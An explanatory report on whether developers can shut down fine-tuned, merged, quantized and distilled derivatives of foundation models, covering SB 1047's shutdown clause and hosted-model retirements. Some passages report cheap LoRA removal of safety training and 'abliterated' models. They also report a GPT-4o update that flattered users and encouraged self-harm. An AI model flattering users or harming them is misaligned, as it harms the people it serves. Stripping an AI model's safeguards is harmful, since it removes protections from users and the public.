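# Shutting Down Models Derived from a Foundation Model

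## Derivative models and where they run

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Much of this adaptation happens outside the company that trained the original. For example, a hospital supplier might train the model further on medical text, a hobbyist might compress it to fit on a laptop, and a software firm might build a product on top of it. A derivative model is a copy, a retrained version, a combination or any other modification of the foundation model, also called the base model.

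Policymakers have sometimes wanted developers to be able to shut down their models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required this and had its own definition of a derivative. Whether the original developer can shut down a derivative that someone else made depends largely on what the derivative consists of and whose machines run it.

### Weights and the machines that run them

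A model is a set of files containing numbers, called weights, arranged in rectangular tables (matrices). Running the model means turning the user's text into numbers and passing them through one matrix after another. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same until someone trains the model again. In *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, an article on copyright, Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call a model by itself "an inert artifact". It does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware and adds the software needed to run it. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and the hardware can run the model.

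Hardware can be an obstacle to running a model. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes when stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for running it at 11 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost at least $300,000 before servers. An 8-billion-weight model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, however, can run on a personal computer. *Beyond Release* also distinguishes between local hosting, which uses the user's own hardware, self-hosting, which includes machines the user rents from a cloud company, and external hosting, which another organisation handles entirely.

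Here, a hosted model is one whose weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. Users send the model requests over a network. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, usually from a model hub, a website that offers weights to the public. Hugging Face runs the best-known hub.

### Ways of building on a model

Fine-tuning continues training from the finished weights on new data, usually far less than the original run used. In full fine-tuning every weight can change, and the result is a new set of files as large as the old one. This takes a lot of memory for big models. Solaiman and colleagues put the figure for Llama 3.1 405B at 3.25 terabytes, about four times what the model needs to run at 16 bits.

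Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the usual way round that cost. It leaves the original matrix alone and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a weight matrix of the base model, W′ is the matrix that the adapted model uses, and B and A are two thin matrices that hold all the changes from the new training. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 32,768 numbers, so the adapter adds 65,536, or 0.39% of the original. The product of B and A is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so it can be added to W. A correction of rank 8 can combine at most eight independent patterns of change, and some tasks may need more.

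Someone who has trained an adapter can publish it as a small separate file, which is useless without a copy of the base model. They can also add it to the base model's weights and publish the result, W′, as a complete model that no longer needs the base. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) found valid adapter files in 49,982 (about 6%) of the 833,149 Hugging Face models whose records it could use. This count misses adapters that their makers had already merged into the weights.

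Adapters also make it cheap to remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

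Merging combines the weights of several models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. It works best between fine-tunes of the same base model, because their matrices have the same shape and similar values. Many such fine-tunes are public. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used 12 from Hugging Face for each base model it examined. Those for Llama 3.2 3B included versions for mathematics and coding, one for safety, and one labelled "abliterated", which means it was edited to stop refusing requests. The developers of the models combined in a merge may never have heard of one another.

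Quantization stores the same weights with fewer bits. At 8 bits per weight instead of 16, Llama 3.1 405B shrinks to 405 gigabytes and fits on 8 H100s. Quantization may reduce accuracy, but it requires no new training, and the result is for most purposes the same model.

Other additions don't change the model's weights. A firm can write standing instructions (a prompt) that the model receives before each user's question, connect the model to a search engine or database, or build a program around it that lets it carry out tasks in many steps. The result can be a substantial product, but it stops working when the underlying model does, unless the product's owner can switch to another model.

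In distillation, a developer trains a new model, often a smaller one, to imitate an existing model, typically by using the existing model's answers as training data. The new model can have a different design and need not contain any of the existing model's weights. The developer needs enough of the existing model's outputs, but does not need access to its weights.

People often apply these methods one after another. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models derived two or more times accounted for 7% of Hugging Face downloads. By method, supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) accounted for 21% of downloads, continued pretraining (more of the general training that produced the base) for 16%, and quantization for 4%.

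### One base model with six descendants

Suppose a developer trains a base model, sells access to it over the internet and also publishes the weights, as DeepSeek did with its v3 model. The model has six descendants. This report calls them "descendants" rather than "derivatives" because a product that only calls the base model doesn't modify it, and people disagree about whether a distilled model is a derivative.

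- (A) A customer sends training examples to the developer's fine-tuning service. The developer makes the fine-tune, keeps its weights on its own servers and lets the customer use it through the developer's interface.
- (B) A firm sells a legal-research product whose software passes every question to the hosted base model. The firm holds no weights.
- (C) A bank buys a customised copy, which runs on the bank's machines inside a closed network that the developer cannot enter.
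- (D) A volunteer downloads the published weights, fine-tunes them and puts the result on a model hub for anyone to take.
- (E) A company fine-tunes the same download for its own use, runs it on its own machines and tells nobody.
- (F) A competitor collects a large number of answers from the hosted model and trains a new model on them.

Only A and B run on machines that the developer or its cloud partner operates. C, D and E contain the base model's weights in altered form, and F contains none of those weights. D and E are less distinct than they seem, because each person who downloads D and runs it at home creates another private copy, and the hub's page for D does not show where those copies are.

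### How many derivatives are in circulation

Of the six, D is the one that outsiders can count, though the numbers depend heavily on the method. The most recent figure covers only one family, Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face's autumn survey counted more than 170,000 models built on Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese press account published on 1 December. The article does not give Hugging Face's method, but the figure is consistent with the hub's earlier ones. Constellation Research quotes the August 2026 edition, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models, with Qwen gaining roughly 180 to 210 a day. At that pace, Qwen would have about 175,000 derivatives four months later.

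Most such counts rely on what uploaders declare. A model's description on Hugging Face has a field for the base model, which researchers use to reconstruct family trees. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) used this field and left out every model without an entry. Such counts miss any fine-tune whose maker left the field blank. Searching by name instead gives a much larger number. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base and over 200,000 repositories tagged with its name, according to Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas*. In August, Fortune (2026) reported a statement in which Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count that month. Alibaba's figure is best treated as an upper claim, at least until the company publishes its method.

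Hugging Face has no single marker for quantized copies, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) identified them by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

There does not seem to be a reliable total of derivatives for the whole hub. Hugging Face's public listing, *Models*, showed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026, including both originals and derivatives. Toh and Jain say that a substantial share of the models on public repositories are fine-tunes, merges and quantizations of comparatively few base releases, but they give no figure. The August figures for two families, Qwen and Google, add up to about 234,000 declared derivatives, which is probably the soundest minimum.

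Most of these models are hardly used. A Chinese summary of the August survey, 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, reports that 85.6% of models on the hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes derivatives with five downloads or fewer for this reason. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because the hub counts requests for files and a single automated program can make a great many.

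Popular derivatives can quickly overtake the original in downloads. In the October listing, DeepSeek's own copy of its V4.1 Flash model, last updated 11 days before, showed 117,000 downloads, while a quantized version from another group showed 1.38 million. The same page also listed an "abliterated" version and an "uncensored" one from two other uploaders. If DeepSeek had wanted to withdraw the model at that point, taking down its own page would have solved only a small part of the problem.

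### What "shutdown" can mean

People use "shutting down" for at least three different acts. Stopping operation means that a copy of the model no longer runs, so it produces nothing for anyone. Stopping access means that particular users can no longer reach the model, although it may still run for others or for the developer's own staff. Stopping distribution means that nobody can get a new copy from a given source, but it doesn't affect copies people already have.

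In the example, the developer could cancel the account behind B, which would stop one firm's access but leave A running. If the hub deleted D, distribution there would stop, but E would be unaffected. A law or company policy that provides for "shutdown" without specifying the act could mean any of these actions.

A developer that hosts its model can do all three, and can also take milder steps. Toh and Jain list monitoring use, limiting request rates, revoking access, updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and note that the developer can do none of these to a copy somebody has downloaded. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b.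 OpenAI had published that model's weights, which were being downloaded over 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and there is no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they hold.

Technical control over a copy is the ability to make it stop, through access to the machine, control of the login system, or a working lock in the software. Legal control is the right to have it stopped under a licence, contract or statute. Different parties often hold the two. The developer can switch off A within minutes, though its contract with the customer may oblige it to keep the service running. With C, the contract may well entitle the developer to end the bank's use, but someone at the bank has to turn the machine off. The licence on the published weights may give the developer rights against the owner of E, but these are of little practical use while the developer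 doesn't know E exists. F is harder still, since the developer may have only the terms under which the competitor bought answers from the developer's model.

A hub can delete D, and a cloud provider can cut off a customer who rents its machines, without the developer's consent. The developer itself may have to ask these companies to act or go to court. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution in different jurisdictions. A developer with a good legal claim may therefore have to pursue it against several parties, under several legal systems, to stop the versions derived from a single model.

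## What California's SB 1047 meant by "full shutdown"

SB 1047 was a California bill on the safety of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024, and the legislature passed it at the end of August. It would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before it started training such a model. The definition of a full shutdown changed several times before the bill passed, and most of the argument was about copies held by people other than the developer.

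The bill applied to few models. The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that both houses passed, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a June 18 hearing, put the computing threshold at roughly ten times what any model had used at the time. The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The cases discussed here assume a base model large enough to be covered.

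### How the definition changed

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Fine-tunes that no longer counted as derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| February 7, as introduced | The covered model, with all copies and derivatives, on machines held by "a person" | None |
| June 5 | The same, on machines held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exemption for some licensed models | Those using over 25% of the original model's computing |
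| June 18, committee amendments | Any of: training, the covered model, all derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Those using over 3 × 10²⁵ operations |
| August 22, and the enrolled text | All of: training, plus the covered model and its derivatives where a developer controls them | Those using over 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costing over $10 million |

The bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had the widest wording. Its definition covered every copy and derivative on all computers and storage devices "within custody, control, or possession of a person". A "person" could be any individual, company or nongovernmental group, not just the developer. Read literally, the bill required the developer to have a way to stop copies on strangers' machines. The drafters may have meant "a person" to be whoever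 carries out the shutdown, but a company about to publish its weights could hardly rely on that more forgiving reading.

The duty lapsed only once the developer made a "positive safety determination", meaning it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's draft of April 16 renamed this a "limited duty exemption" and left the definition of full shutdown unchanged.

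Supporters of open models worried that only closed models could meet the requirement, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In response, the California Legislature's draft of June 5 replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or "a person that operates a computing cluster", which in practice means a very large data centre. It also exempted models obtained under a licence that the licensor neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. A public licence that anyone accepts by downloading the files fits that description.

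This draft named cluster operators, so it still covered a stranger's copy running in a large data centre unless the licence exemption applied. The exemption may also have been too broad. Customers of a hosted model accept standard terms that nobody negotiates too, so a developer could have argued that the shutdown did not cover its ordinary paying users.

The Assembly committee's amendments of June 18 added the phrase "controlled by a developer" to the definition of full shutdown. The committee gave two reasons. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model rather than into the model itself, and the definition would no longer cover derivatives outside the developer's control. The amendments also closed a loophole. Earlier drafts exempted derivatives from most duties and treated an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a developer could have copied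 its own model to another set of machines and claimed the exemption. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, but limited some of those responsibilities to what the developer controls.

In the June wording, the qualifier about control applied only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. A summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory reproduces that version. The June wording also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three items, so a developer able to halt only its training run could have claimed compliance. The California Legislature's draft of August 22 fixed both problems, and its definitions of full shutdown and of a derivative match those in the enrolled text.

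### What the enrolled text required

Section 22602(k) of the enrolled text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of a covered model controlled by a developer, and the operation of all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. This is what the report earlier called stopping operation, and it would not have required a developer to delete the weights or ask a model hub to remove them.

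Section 22602(f) listed four kinds of derivative:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy changed after training in some way other than fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned within limits set by computing power and cost
- a copy combined with other software

All four are copies. A distilled model, such as F in the earlier example, is not a copy, so the list would not have included it. It could still have been a covered model in its own right if its maker had spent enough on training it.

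The developer had to have the shutdown capability in place "before beginning to initially train" the model, when no derivative yet existed. It also had to re-evaluate its capabilities and safeguards every year. Releasing the weights would not have breached the shutdown duty, because the definition covered only copies the developer controlled. A developer with ten hosted copies and a million downloaded ones would have needed the ability to shut down only the ten hosted copies.

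Section 22603(a)(3)(H) required each developer to describe in detail, in its written safety and security protocol, the conditions that would trigger a full shutdown. The bill did not list any itself. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state's Attorney General the full one on request. Since the developer also had to implement the protocol as written, a condition it set for itself could have become binding. The other likely route to a shutdown was section 22603(c), which prohibited a developer from using a covered model or making it available when there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

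When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, which the bill defined as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, public health or safety in the state. If a water utility relied on a hosted fine-tune, the developer might warn the utility first or stop that fine-tune last. It's less clear whether the developer could leave the fine-tune running, because a full shutdown meant stopping every derivative under its control. The clause also didn't specify how the developer should find out which customers ran critical infrastructure.

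Amendments in August reduced the courts' role. The June version, as the Assembly committee summarised it, let the Attorney General seek a court order for a full shutdown, or for deletion of the model and its weights, in cases of harm or imminent risk. Nathan Calvin wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August changes removed both remedies. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The enrolled text kept ordinary injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge could probably still have ordered a developer to stop a model. Fines were available only where a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that never built the shutdown capability would have faced only an injunction until then. The limit for a first violation was 10% of the cost of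 the computing used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model.

Section 22604(a)(6) placed a separate duty on operators of computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources used "to train or operate models under the customer's control". The June version had covered only resources used to train a covered model. Adding "operate" extended the clause to models in everyday use, whoever had made the original. No other shutdown provision in the bill covered derivatives outside the original developer's control.

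Few derivatives would have met the conditions. A computing cluster had to be capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. Someone renting the 11 H100 processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B has about 10¹⁶ operations per second, and would need almost 300 years to perform the same number. The bill set no time limit for "sufficient to train a covered model", but the phrase cannot sensibly include that customer. The clause also did not specify when the operator should use its shutdown capability, and gave the developer of the base model no right to request a shutdown. An operator that ignored the duty would have faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation.

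### Three fine-tunes under the enrolled text

The first case is a company that spends $50,000 on computing to fine-tune published weights and runs the result on its own machines, like E in the earlier example. The original developer doesn't control this copy, so no version of "full shutdown" from June 18 onwards would have included it. The company would have had no duties under the bill. Calvin explained that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning was not a "developer" under the bill, and no agency could change that figure. The Attorney General could sue only over violations of the bill, which a company without duties under it could not commit.

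If the same $50,000 fine-tune ran on the original developer's servers, as with A, the developer would plainly control it, but on a literal reading it might not be a derivative. Paragraph (f)(3) described a copy fine-tuned with computing power "not exceeding" 3 × 10²⁵ operations, "the cost of which [...] exceeds" $10 million. Both conditions had to hold, and a $50,000 fine-tune meets only the first. It doesn't fit the first two kinds of derivative either, because it isn't an unmodified copy and its changes come from fine-tuning.

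This was very probably a drafting mistake. The June 18 wording had no minimum cost and covered every fine-tune up to the computing limit. The August amendments added the $10 million figure to keep people doing small fine-tunes from becoming developers, and the drafters seem to have inserted the same phrase into the definition of a derivative, where it instead excluded small fine-tunes from the definition. At the price implied by the bill's main thresholds ($100 million for 10²⁶ operations), $10 million buys 10²⁵ operations. Paragraph (f)(3) would then have covered only fine-tunes between 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which would exclude almost everything on a model hub. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill's scope, defines a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

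A court could have reached the simpler result. Section 7 of the August 22 draft, which the enrolled text kept, required courts to construe the act liberally to carry out its purposes. The fourth kind of derivative, a copy combined with other software, might also have applied, since every model needs software to run. But that reading would make the limits in paragraph (f)(3) pointless. Some fine-tunes would also have qualified because they contain an unmodified copy of the base model, as when a LoRA adapter is stored as a separate file and leaves the base weights unchanged. Merging the adapter into the weights would have changed the legal analysis, even though the model would behave the same.

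The gap would have made little practical difference for the hosted fine-tune, because a developer that can stop its base model can usually also stop the fine-tunes on its servers. It could have mattered more for the bill's other duties, which required developers to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk and take reasonable care to prevent them from causing critical harm. On the literal reading, those duties did not name cheap fine-tunes, including the kind that removed Llama 2-Chat's safety training for under $200. A separate requirement to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", which included fine-tuning of any size, would have closed part of the gap.

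The third case is a fine-tune that uses more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and costs more than $10 million. This creates a new covered model, and whoever made it becomes its developer and must have a shutdown capability before starting. The original developer is no longer responsible for it as a derivative. Mowshowitz points out in *Guide to SB 1047* that both conditions are necessary, so a fine-tune that costs enough but uses too little computing power remains a derivative of the original. Calvin added that a single developer had to meet both thresholds by itself. If five firms in succession each fine-tuned the model for $8 million, none of them would have become a developer unless they had coordinated to evade the rule.

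The Assembly committee doubted that the computing threshold was in the right place. The original developer would remain responsible for a model's safety until further training used almost a third as much computing power as the original training, and the committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible". It also cited OpenAI's claim that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee estimated that these would contain about 200,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 13 trillion in GPT-4's original training. The GPT-4 number came from leaked figures that the committee considered only roughly reliable. Fine-tuning can therefore change a model's behaviour long before it uses enough computing power to shift responsibility away from the original developer. The amendments let a state agency adjust the computing threshold from 2027, but nobody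 proposed a threshold based on behaviour.

### The dispute over released models

The California Chamber of Commerce argued for industry, in a statement the Assembly committee quoted in June, that the bill would make open releases harder. It said the bill required developers to design models that could be shut down and exposed them to liability for other people's uses "over which they have no control". The Chamber thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. It was responding to the June 5 draft, and it quoted that draft's licence exemption and called the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

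The committee said that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. It assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch". The *Section-By-Section Summary* interprets the final text the same way, saying that a developer has no duty to be able to shut down other people's copies of released weights because it does not control them.

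In Fortune in early August 2024, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill's "kill switch" would make developers reluctant to build on models that might later be deleted. The version then in print was dated July 3, and by then the committee's amendments had limited the shutdown of derivatives to those a developer controlled, so the bill did not require what she described. It gave developers no new power to delete downloaded copies and did not require them to build a lock into the weights. Her objection was much stronger against the February wording.

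The reply is a good answer to the claim that open-weight developers could not comply, because under the enrolled text they could do so by being able to turn off their own servers. It doesn't answer the Chamber's point about liability, which came from other clauses. Those clauses required developers to test derivatives, take reasonable care over them and withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and none of these duties depended on control. The August amendments softened them by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". As Calvin described, the amendments also made clear that a developer would be liable only if its model had materially enabled the harm, and not if a bad actor could have done the same without it.

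These clauses may even have made it more important that a developer could not shut down a model after releasing its weights. In deciding whether a release posed an unreasonable risk, the developer would have to consider that it could not take the weights back, whereas it could introduce a hosted model cautiously and withdraw access if it discovered a danger. The bill allowed open releases, but a careful lawyer might well have advised more testing first, or no release at all for a borderline model. Critics were right that the bill could discourage open releases, but the shutdown clause was not the cause.

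For people worried about dangerous derivatives, the reply has the opposite weakness, because it leaves almost all released copies outside any shutdown duty. In the earlier example, the developer would have needed to be able to stop A and the base model on which B depends. It would have had no such duty for the volunteer's published fine-tune (D) or the company's private one (E), and neither would anyone else, except a cluster operator with an unusually large customer. If the weights were stolen, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft to the Attorney General, but no duty to shut down the thief's copy, which would have been outside its control.

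This design has a reasonable defence. A developer can't stop copies it can't reach, so requiring it to do so would amount to banning the release of covered models' weights. The bill instead put the decision before release, when the developer still had a choice. This works if testing finds the danger in time. The enrolled text offers very little if someone discovers a dangerous capability six months after release or creates one by fine-tuning. It required no recall or takedown, and developers had to report safety incidents only if they involved the covered model or derivatives that the developer controlled.

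### Control over rented machines

The enrolled text did not define "controlled". The omission matters when developers rent machines from cloud companies, as they often do, because one company then owns the hardware while another decides what runs on it. It hardly matters for a developer running its model in its own data centre.

In earlier drafts, from February until June 5, the definition expressly included "any computer or storage device remotely provided by agreement", which describes a rented cloud server well. The June 18 amendments removed those words along with the rest of the old definition. The committee's stated purpose was to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, and there is no sign that it meant to exclude the developer's own rented machines. The best evidence against such a reading is the cluster clause's phrase "models under the customer's control", which implies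 that a customer renting someone else's machines controls the models it runs there. On that reading, a developer controls its model on a rented cloud because it can start and stop the model, even though the cloud company owns the processors and could also cut the power. By the same logic, a downstream firm that rents machines to run a downloaded fine-tune controls that copy, and the original developer does not.

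It is harder to say whether a developer "controlled" a model when a cloud company sells access to it as part of its own service. The developer may have a contractual right to have the model withdrawn, but only the cloud company's staff can actually stop it. Similarly, the bank in example C runs its copy on a closed network, though the contract may let the developer end the bank's use of it. If "controlled" meant having a legal right to stop the model, the full shutdown would have included both copies, and the developer would have needed a way to stop them promptly. If it meant being able to stop the model in practice, the bank's copy would probably have been excluded. The second meaning fits better with a duty to have a "capability".

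Under the practical meaning, however, a developer could have reduced its shutdown duty by giving up control, for example by delivering weights to large customers instead of hosting the model for them. The enrolled text voided contract terms that shifted liability to customers, and it let courts disregard corporate structures designed to limit liability unreasonably. Neither provision addressed a developer that sold copies of its model. Such a developer would still have owed reasonable care over the derivatives, but it would no longer have had to keep a way to turn them off.

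### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). His veto message mainly criticised how the bill selected models. He argued that focusing on the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

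None of these reasons concerned the shutdown duty or its limit to models the developer controlled. The point about smaller models is relevant to derivatives, though, because the bill would not have covered a specialised fine-tune of a base model below the $100 million threshold, regardless of who hosted it or what it could do. Because the bill never took effect, no court had to decide whether a $50,000 fine-tune was a derivative, or who controls a model on a rented server.

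## Switching off derivatives that the developer hosts

Hosted models are the easiest to shut down, and they are the only copies that SB 1047 clearly required a developer to be able to stop. Developers switch them off regularly, usually because a newer model has replaced them. Two events in 2026 were less routine. In June, the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to withdraw its two newest models on the day it received the order. In August, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying a large customer, the coding tool Cursor.

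### Fine-tuning through the developer's interface

A customer who wants a specialised version of a hosted model, like A in the earlier example, never handles the model itself. According to OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the customer prepares example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads them as a file, requests a training job on a chosen base model, and tests the result. OpenAI runs the training on its own machines and keeps the new weights there.

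The customer receives only a name for the fine-tuned model, which appears in the record of the training job once OpenAI has finished the training. One example in OpenAI's documentation is "ft:gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14:openai:custom-model-name:7p4lURel", which contains the base model and its version date, the organisation, a label the customer chose and a short code. The customer includes this name in each request to reach its own version. Because the customer has no model file to copy to another machine, it can no longer use its version if OpenAI stops accepting the name.

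A host can store a fine-tune as a complete set of weights or as an adapter. With adapters, one copy of the base model's weights, W, can serve a thousand customers, each with a different pair of small matrices, B and A. The host can stop all thousand fine-tunes by removing W, without knowing what any of them do or who uses them. It can also delete one customer's B and A and leave the other 999 fine-tunes running.

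A complete set of weights could keep running without the base model, so the host would have to stop it separately. The host can do this easily because it has a record of every fine-tune it stores. In both cases, though, the host can stop selling the base model without removing its weights. It can refuse new requests to the base model and still keep W in memory for the fine-tunes that need it.

### What happens to fine-tunes when the base model retires

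OpenAI has used both approaches. The table combines its current list of retirements with an earlier version from June 2026, *Deprecations*. The dates are the ones OpenAI announced.

| Base model | Base model ends | Customers' fine-tunes end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | September 13, 2024 | Not affected by this retirement |
| babbage-002 and davinci-002 | September 28, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
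| GPT-4.1 nano | October 23, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 | January 14, 2027 |

In the GPT-3.5 case, customers could keep using their existing fine-tuned models but could not make new ones from that version. Earlier, in January 2024, OpenAI had closed its first fine-tuning system. Models made with it stopped working, and customers had to train new ones on newer base models.

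OpenAI currently shuts down fine-tunes of the models it lists for retirement on the same schedule as their base models. The page that states this rule also says, confusingly, that fine-tunes end when the base model is "deprecated", a word OpenAI elsewhere uses for a model that still works but has a retirement date. Users in a forum thread, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, took the word to mean the actual shutdown, which fits the rule better.

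OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. New customers lost access in May 2026, and existing ones can create training jobs only until January 6, 2027. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down eight days later, so a customer who fine-tunes either model on January 5 could use the result for nine days. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer asked whether the money spent on a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tune would be wasted. It largely would be, though the customer still has the training examples.

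OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may shut down preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. It reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. The notice for GPT-4.1, dated October 14, gave three months. That is half the minimum for generally available models, unless OpenAI puts the versions covered by the notice in a different category.

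OpenAI uses "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. Some customers may be able to keep using the model by buying dedicated capacity, so it may stay in operation after most users lose access. A shutdown for safety reasons would have to end those private arrangements too.

Cloud companies that sell the same models have their own retirement dates. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, retires fine-tunes on a different schedule from the equivalent base models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a compilation of providers' dates by a small technical website, notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own schedules for Claude. A model can therefore disappear from its developer's own service while a cloud partner still sells it. This is inconvenient in an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency the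 developer needs the partner to withdraw the model too.

The effect on a product that only calls the base model, like B, depends on how the host handles requests for a retired model. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) warns that requests to OpenAI's retired models return an error. Google, by contrast, planned to redirect requests for two of its Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones from December 1. B's software would then keep running on a model its owner had never tested, a failure that is less disruptive than an error but harder to notice.

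### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Planned retirements show little about how fast a developer can act under pressure. The best evidence comes from June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems.

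Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12. The directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, and left its other models running.

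The programmer Willison (2026) recorded when he lost access to Fable 5 by running a script that sent it a short greeting about once a minute. The 36th attempt succeeded shortly before 9:58 pm Eastern time, and the next failed at 9:59 pm with a message to use Claude Opus 4.8 instead. That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive arrived. That delay includes the time Anthropic needed to read the order and decide what to do, which may have been most of it. His log covers only one account, and other users may have lost access earlier or later.

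Anthropic could therefore switch off a particular model quickly, but it could not do so only for users of particular nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that "we had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An account's billing address or location doesn't establish a user's nationality, since a French citizen can work in Texas. The problem is worse for a product like B, where the developer's customer is a firm whose own customers type the questions. The developer can see the firm's account but often doesn't know who is making each request.

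Anthropic could select users by organisation much more easily. On June 26 the government allowed it to restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. A developer can reopen access for a list of accounts because it already knows its account holders. How coarse a hosted switch is therefore depends partly on the rule it has to enforce. A developer that had checked its users' identities in advance could have applied the June 12 order more narrowly, but it would have had to collect nationality data from a great many people who had done nothing wrong.

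The suspension of Fable 5 also affected the many products and resellers through which it reached users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warned that companies with Fable 5 built into their systems could lose service even if all their staff were American. It told them to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that called either model, including through settings that automatically select the newest model. The firm also suggested checking whether any outside provider could still send requests to a suspended model. This advice was precautionary and does not show that any provider could, but it points to a difficulty for customers, who may not know which model a supplier's product uses.

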